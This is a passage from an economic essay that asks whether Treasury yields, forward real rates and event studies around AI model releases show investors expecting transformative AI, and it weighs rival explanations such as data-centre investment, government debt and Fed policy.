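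The 2020 pandemic is a cleaner test because the evidence accumulated in public. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, yet the S&P 500 set a record on 19 February before falling 34% by 23 March. Investors seem to have been slow to take an exponential process seriously, which is why some people who expect rapid AI progress find the episode instructive. But investors had some reason for calm, because health authorities had contained SARS in 2003 and reported cases in China were slowing by mid-February. Bond investors may have reacted a little sooner than shareholders. The thirty-year real yield fell from an average of 0.43% in January to 0.29% in February, but moves of that size are common.

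Bond yields became harder to interpret in March. Lustig notes that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 68 basis points in eight trading days, between 9 and 18 March, as the economic outlook was collapsing. Worse prospects should have lowered yields, but investors were selling even their safest assets to raise cash.

Both episodes are evidence that prices don't absorb all public information at once, but in each, investors caught up within weeks. A month's delay would hardly matter to a forecast for the 2040s. People also remember 1914 and 2020 because investors were surprised, just as Chow and colleagues chose the *Challenger* disaster and the lithium story because investors got them right. None of these four cases shows how often investors foresee a change that takes decades.

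### Why a large error should not last

The best reply to these obstacles is that they limit small corrections more than large ones. Treasuries are among the easiest assets to trade. Private investors held $17 trillion of them at the start of 2023, and a trader can sell long bonds short on a large scale through futures contracts. American Action Forum's *Hedge Funds in the Treasury Market* reports that hedge funds, which invest with borrowed money and are less regulated than ordinary funds, own a record 8% or so of all Treasuries, more than any single foreign country. Some already make the bet that Chow and colleagues described, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds up bearish bets as long end Treasury rout deepens*, though the worry it quotes is that there are too many bonds and too few buyers.

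Much of that 8% does nothing to correct the overall level of yields. Many hedge funds buy Treasuries and sell futures on them at the same time to earn the small difference between the two prices. Their profit barely depends on whether yields are 2% or 5%.

Correcting long-term bond yields could take an enormous amount of selling. If yields rise 9 basis points for each 1% increase in supply, raising them by one percentage point would require short sales worth about 11% of the market, or $1.9 trillion at its 2023 size. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the ordinary auctions that the estimate comes from, and it assumes that no other investors change their minds. If most investors learned the same thing at once, prices could move sharply with very little trading.

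A trader's reward rises steeply with the size of the pricing error. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, making the January 2023 bond worth about $11 instead of $100. A trader who knew the chance was that high could have put up plenty of collateral, survived every setback in the table and still made a large profit. If the true chance had been 20% and the jump twenty years away, the bond would have been worth about $85, and the trader would have had to endure equally large swings to earn $15.

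Companies can also act on a belief that rates are too low, by issuing thirty-year bonds at a fixed rate. Unlike short sellers, they don't have to post more collateral if yields fall. Technology companies can do this on a scale that few hedge funds can match. Reuters reports that Meta, Oracle and others raised $250 billion in debt markets in roughly the first five months of 2026. They could have locked in far lower rates in 2021, when the government's thirty-year real yield was mostly below zero. Yet the five largest spenders invested less than half as much in 2022 as in 2025, although their executives knew more about AI than almost any bond trader. They may have had nothing worth building at the time, since capable models and the chips to run them were still scarce. But if they had been confident in 2021 that a boom was coming, borrowing cheaply for the long term would have been the easiest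 way to profit from it.

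## What interest rates have done as AI has advanced

Real interest rates have risen since 2021, but mostly at times when AI was not the obvious cause. The ten-year real yield averaged −1.07% in August 2021, 1.52% in November 2022 and 2.41% in October 2023, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so about three quarters of the rise came before most investors had heard of generative AI. The US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates during those years to bring down inflation. The nominal ten-year yield rose from 1.19% to 4.98% between August 2021 and October 2023, and The FRED Blog's *Recent behavior of the 10-year Treasury yield* attributes this partly to the Fed's policy.

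Yields then showed no clear trend for more than two years while AI improved quickly. On 27 February 2026 the ten-year real yield was 1.72%, according to *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, only 0.2 points above its average in the month of ChatGPT's release. It then climbed steeply, averaging 2.78% in October 2026, the highest for any month since November 2008, according to FRED. The ordinary ten-year yield passed 5% in late summer and reached 5.29% before easing in early October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). On 4 December it closed at 5.01%, which Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026) splits into a real yield of 2.90% and expected inflation of 2.11%.

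### Near and distant rates

Comparing bonds of different lengths shows which years investors expect to have high rates. Since a thirty-year yield is roughly the average of the rates over its life, the rate for years 10 to 30 is about

$$f = \frac{30\,y_{30} - 10\,y_{10}}{20}$$

where y₁₀ and y₃₀ are the two real yields. The table applies this formula to monthly averages, except for the daily figures for February 2026 and for December 2026. The thirty-year figure for February comes from *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, and the ten-year figure for May comes from ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, an archive of FRED's data. The last thirty-year figure is the estimate used earlier for late November.

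| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield | Implied rate, years 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.04% | 0.43% | 0.6% |
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% | −0.1% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% | 1.5% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% | 2.1% |
| February 2026 | 1.72% | 2.43% | 2.8% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% | 3.1% |
| December 2026 | 2.90% | about 3.0% | about 3.1% |

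Between January 2023 and May 2026, the rate for years 10 to 30 rose by 1.6 percentage points and the ten-year yield by about 0.8. Since then, the ten-year yield has risen by almost 0.9 points, while the rate for years 10 to 30 has barely changed. These calculations are rough, because long yields include a term premium and the thirty-year bond trades less easily, but they suggest that the rises before and after May 2026 have different causes.

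### What is left of the 2023 argument

Chow and colleagues argued from low real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI. Real rates have since risen, so that premise no longer holds. This does not show that investors now expect transformative AI, because rates can rise for many other reasons. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.1% from 2003 to 2007, when hardly any investor was thinking about AI.

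The thirty-year real yield is now about 3.0%, slightly above the 2.8% that their model gives if nobody expects transformative AI. If AI accounts for only that 0.2-point difference, the earlier formula implies about a 6% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, compared with 38% if AI accounts for the whole rise in yields since January 2023. The two estimates differ so much because the model does not explain why yields were so low in 2023.

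Today's yields are still strong evidence that investors do not widely expect transformative AI within a few years, because in the same model a 50% chance of it would put the thirty-year yield above 10%.

Halperin said that a rise of another percentage point would surprise him. Since then, the ten-year real yield has risen by 1.1 points, but the thirty-year yield has risen by only about 0.4. If investors had come to expect explosive growth in the 2040s, the thirty-year yield should have risen more than the ten-year.

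### Yields around the release of new models

Many things besides AI affect the level of bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields change around the release of important AI models. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, relied mainly on releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 31 major models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose these four companies because the companies' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

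They measured yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also over a shorter window of 15 days on each side. They started before the release because outside testers often get early access. The research group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the regressions, the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

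The long windows overlap heavily, since sixteen of the release dates are in 2025. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to about 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so the average day falls in more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases near a given day, which works properly only if every release has a similar effect.

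#### Could it be chance?

To find out how often falls this large would happen by chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields in the same way around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. In a second test, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

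The results are p-values, which give the probability of seeing a change at least this extreme if the releases had no effect. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. Because Andrews and Farboodi tested bonds of many maturities, they corrected the p-values for the greater chance that a result would look significant by accident.

| Releases | Window on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
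|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 15 days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 dates | 30 days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 15 days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 30 days | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 15 days | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 30 days | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the fall is significant only in the short window and only under the random-dates test. Andrews and Farboodi recommend doubling the smaller p-value to get a single answer for both windows, which gives 0.078.

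The evidence is stronger for releases that surprised forecasters. Metaculus asks its users when a general AI system will first be announced. Andrews and Farboodi call a release "faster" if the median forecast moved closer to the present around the release date, and "slower" if it moved further away. Yields fell significantly only around the faster releases. In the short window, the rank correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the ten-year real yield was 0.61. In the longer window, it was only 0.22 and no longer significant.

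The fall in yields around faster releases holds up under several checks. Andrews and Farboodi dropped each release in turn, controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and compared the results with placebo dates drawn from Fed meetings, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. Removing some combinations of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though the direction stays the same. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, the result was similar but weaker.

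Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 showed little unusual movement around the releases. That is odd if the releases contained enough news to move Treasury yields. But share prices are much more volatile than bond yields, so a moderate reaction would be hard to detect.

#### What the fall implies about growth

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Ramsey rule to estimate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls. Rates for the period more than ten years ahead fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. If one extra point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points (a σ of 0.5), this fall implies that investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. Alternatively, investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points.

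Multiplying the cut in expected growth per release by 30 releases gives a total of 1.47 percentage points a year. That is hard to believe, since most forecasters expected growth of about 2% and were raising their productivity forecasts at the time. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

A lower perceived risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation either, because it would not change the price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked ones. That relative price rose around the releases at maturities of nine years or more, so investors may have lowered their expectations of inflation. The models in which AI enriches people who don't buy bonds, or makes government debt safer, could explain falling yields without lower growth. However, the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around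 the releases, which counts against the safer-debt explanation.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when progress disappointed. The most likely reason is that even the slower releases were not really bad news. The average probability on Metaculus that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by 0.5 points around the slower releases and by 1.3 points around the faster ones.

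### Open and closed models

Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open releases, using a window of 15 trading days before and after each release.

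| Change over the window, in basis points | Closed-weight | Open-weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year Treasury yield | 13 to 18 lower | 11 to 15 higher | 27 to 30 |
| Thirty-year real yield | 7 to 10 lower | 7 to 9 higher | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pooled the two kinds of release, the effect on yields was close to zero. This matters for the puzzle about the size of the cumulative fall in yields, because if open releases push yields back up, investors need not have made huge cuts to their growth expectations.

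Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and Chinese companies release many of them. To test whether these differences could explain the results, Björkegren compared stronger models with weaker ones, models near the frontier with those further behind, and Chinese open models with others. There was no consistent gap in any of these comparisons. The effect of releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier was also not clearly different from the effect of those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two studies use different samples, dates and windows, and neither has many events.

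The pattern fits the idea that bond yields depend on who gains from AI. The owner of a closed model can charge for access, so the gains may go to a few companies and their shareholders. Everyone else may save more because they expect little extra income or fear for their jobs. An open model makes the technology cheap for every firm, so more people can expect to get richer, and more firms may borrow to adopt it. But it is easy to come up with an explanation like this after seeing the data. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise in yields around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, while the evidence for a fall around closed releases is stronger.

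Other news could also affect the results. DeepSeek released an open model on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's share price did not fall sharply until a week later. A window long enough to include such a delayed reaction also includes a week of unrelated news.

### The rise in the natural rate

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four models to estimate the natural rate, which cannot be observed directly, from daily bond prices. Each model removes the term premium and calculates the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The four estimates rose by between 0.96 and 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025. Surveys of professional forecasters and Fed policymakers show a similar rise of about one point.

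Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the natural rate on only the three days around each piece of news. They did this for 52 fiscal events, such as votes in Congress and estimates of a bill's cost, for 26 AI release dates, and for meetings of the Fed's interest-rate committee. The figures are changes in basis points since each model's low point.

| Days included | Average of the four models | Range |
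|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around fiscal news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −23 to −35 |
| Around Fed meetings | −23 | −6 to −39 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, even though Christensen and Rudebusch included a wide range of events and expected their estimate to be on the high side. That estimate is also not statistically significant. The natural rate fell around AI news and Fed meetings. If the event windows did not overlap, it rose by about 144 basis points on all the other days. They call the rise a puzzle.

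Fed meetings were worth checking because the economist Sebastian Hillenbrand had found that almost the entire decline in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in the three-day windows around them. If investors wait for the Fed's view before deciding what other news means for interest rates, the effects of AI or government borrowing would show up around the meetings instead of on the day of the news. But since 2020, yields have fallen around Fed meetings and risen overall, so this delay cannot explain the increase.

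Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows support Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields fall around AI releases, and unrelated news is much less likely to affect results over such short periods. The two studies are not independent, though, because they use almost the same releases. Christensen and Rudebusch also moved the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, based on Google's records.

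#### How AI news and the trend can point in opposite directions

Yields can fall every time a new AI model comes out and still rise over several years. The table uses Christensen and Rudebusch's figures for the ten-year real yield from January 2020 to September 2025.

| Days | Number | Average daily change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around AI releases | 75 | −1.29 basis points | about −97 |
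| All other days | 1,356 | +0.19 basis points | about +258 |

The ten-year real yield fell by almost one percentage point on the 75 days around AI releases. The natural rate fell by only about 0.28 points on those days, so most of the decline was in risk premiums or in the rates expected over the next few years.

On the other 1,356 days, the yield rose by about 2.6 percentage points in total, or about a fifth of a basis point a day. That daily average is too small relative to the usual daily movements to be statistically different from zero. Studies of daily news are good at detecting sudden changes, but they can miss a slow rise like this one, even when it adds up to a large change in yields.

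AI itself could be such a force. Suppose each new model lowers yields by a few basis points because investors worry about their jobs, while spending on data centres raises yields by 0.1 basis points every trading day. Over 1,431 days the spending would add about 1.4 percentage points, but only 7.5 basis points of that would fall in the 75 days around releases. The study would therefore show AI lowering yields even though its overall effect was to raise them. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors may learn about AI gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and everyday use.

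Neither Andrews and Farboodi nor Christensen and Rudebusch cover the rise in yields during 2026. The ten-year real yield was about 1.85% when Andrews and Farboodi's sample ended in December 2025, more than a percentage point lower than it is now.

### Rival explanations for high yields

#### Investment in data centres

Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which should raise the real interest rate even if nobody expects to be richer in 2050. The effect could be large, since the roughly $1 trillion that the five largest investors may spend in 2027 would be nearly a fifth of total private investment in the United States. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) puts that total at about $5.5 trillion a year.

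However, private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018. Housing and other construction have shrunk as data centres have grown, and the Minneapolis Fed describes the net effect as roughly neutral. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, points out that an economy with a great new opportunity would normally invest more, and that so far the United States has not.

Flat total investment is weak evidence against this explanation, because economists would expect the same result if savings were limited. Technology companies would bid up interest rates until home buyers and builders cut back, leaving total investment unchanged. High rates for any other reason would also reduce building, but if the Fed's fight against inflation were the only cause of high rates, companies would probably be cutting their spending on computers too.

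The investment explanation fits the timing of the latest rise. Extra demand for savings over the next few years should push up the ten-year yield more than the rate for years 10 to 30, and that has been the pattern since May 2026. The explanation fits the evidence from AI releases less well. Andrews and Farboodi note that good news about AI should make companies want to invest more and so raise yields, but yields fell.

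Cristina Arellano, also at the Minneapolis Fed, suggests that the boom might have only a small effect on the natural rate because that rate depends on growth in consumption. Technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. Arellano still expects AI to raise natural rates in the short and medium run.

#### Borrowing by companies and governments

AI companies have started to borrow on a large scale, and investors may want higher yields to buy so many new bonds. Reuters put the total at $250 billion for roughly the first five months of 2026, or about 0.8% of the $32.1 trillion of US government debt outstanding. Somogyi and colleagues estimate that each 1% of extra Treasury supply raises long yields by 9 basis points. If AI bonds have the same effect, that borrowing would raise yields by about 7 basis points, and a full year of borrowing at that pace would raise them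 by about 17. The comparison is rough because company bonds are riskier than Treasuries and appeal to partly different buyers, but AI bond sales alone probably cannot explain a rise of a full percentage point.

Governments now borrow far more. Between 2020 and 2025, the CBO's projection of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP. Christensen and Rudebusch find that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 65 basis points in total around fiscal news, or about 3 basis points for each extra 1% of GDP in projected debt. That estimate matches earlier research and is much larger than the effect on the natural rate, which suggests that debt mostly raises the premium investors demand for holding long bonds. Because distant rates include that premium, the added debt could explain part of their rise between 2023 and early 2026.

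#### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

Expected inflation has not risen, so fear of lasting inflation does not explain the higher yields on ordinary bonds. Vizer calculates that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points in the year to 4 December 2026, with the real yield rising by 1.05 points and expected inflation falling by 0.15.

Inflation can still raise real yields by changing what the Fed does. Consumer prices rose 3.72% in the year to September 2026, and the Fed raised its interest rate that month. A New York Fed model attributes about 0.54 points of the year's rise in the ten-year yield to higher expected short-term rates and the other 0.36 to the term premium. The two-year yield, which depends mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do next, rose by about 1.3 points, more than the ten-year yield. This is the strongest evidence that the recent rise in yields reflects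 expectations about the next few years more than the distant future.

Ordinary economic news also continues to move yields. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) attributes the rise at the start of December to stronger jobs data and a rebound in share prices.

Inflation and AI investment partly overlap as explanations for high interest rates. The Minneapolis Fed reports that demand for data centres has raised the cost of construction materials, and that households that have made money on shares are spending more. Both push up prices, so the Federal Reserve may be keeping rates high partly because of AI.

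#### Expected productivity

Policymakers disagree about whether expected productivity growth should raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued in February 2026 that AI would make companies want to invest more and households, expecting higher wages, want to save less. He had already raised his estimate of the natural rate slightly for this reason. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, and Stephen Miran, who has served as a governor, argue that AI lowers production costs and so reduces inflation, which lets the Fed keep interest rates lower for some time without the economy overheating.

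Investors who agreed with Warsh would expect lower short-term rates and lower inflation after good news about AI, which is roughly what happened around the releases. But Christensen and Rudebusch find no support for this explanation in surveys of forecasters' inflation expectations. The Minneapolis Fed says lower inflation from AI is possible but not yet evident.

Barr's view can explain only part of the rise in yields. Professional forecasters have raised their median forecast of productivity growth by half a percentage point since 2023. That would add half a point to real yields under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, or about 0.3 points on Chow and colleagues' average estimate for inflation-linked bonds. This is between a fifth and a third of the rise in the thirty-year real yield since January 2023. Both estimates depend on people expecting the extra productivity to raise their own consumption.

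### Evidence that could settle the question

Yields over the next few years will help to distinguish between these explanations. If the Fed's fight against inflation caused most of the rise since May, the ten-year real yield should fall once inflation does, while the rate for years 10 to 30 stays where it is. If data centres caused most of it, real yields should stay high as long as construction continues, even with inflation near the Fed's target, and housing should recover when technology companies cut their spending.

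Economists could test the investment explanation sooner by studying company spending announcements. Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren, and Christensen and Rudebusch all date AI news by model releases. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle publish their spending plans on known days, usually with their quarterly results, and bond sales have dates too. If demand for savings is raising rates, real yields should rise when these companies announce more spending than investors expected.

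The rise in distant rates between 2023 and early 2026 is harder to explain. Government debt could have caused it, and so could a growing belief that AI will raise growth after the next decade. If the cause is American debt, countries with sound public finances should have seen a much smaller rise. Researchers have found that the natural rate has risen in many countries since 2020, which points towards a global cause. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that exporters in Asia and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds, or that investors want more compensation for inflation after the post-pandemic surge. A belief in worldwide AI growth would also raise rates in many countries at once. To distinguish it from the other global explanations, economists would need to see households saving less because they expect to be richer, or forecasters raising their forecasts of consumption growth by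 much more than they have so far.
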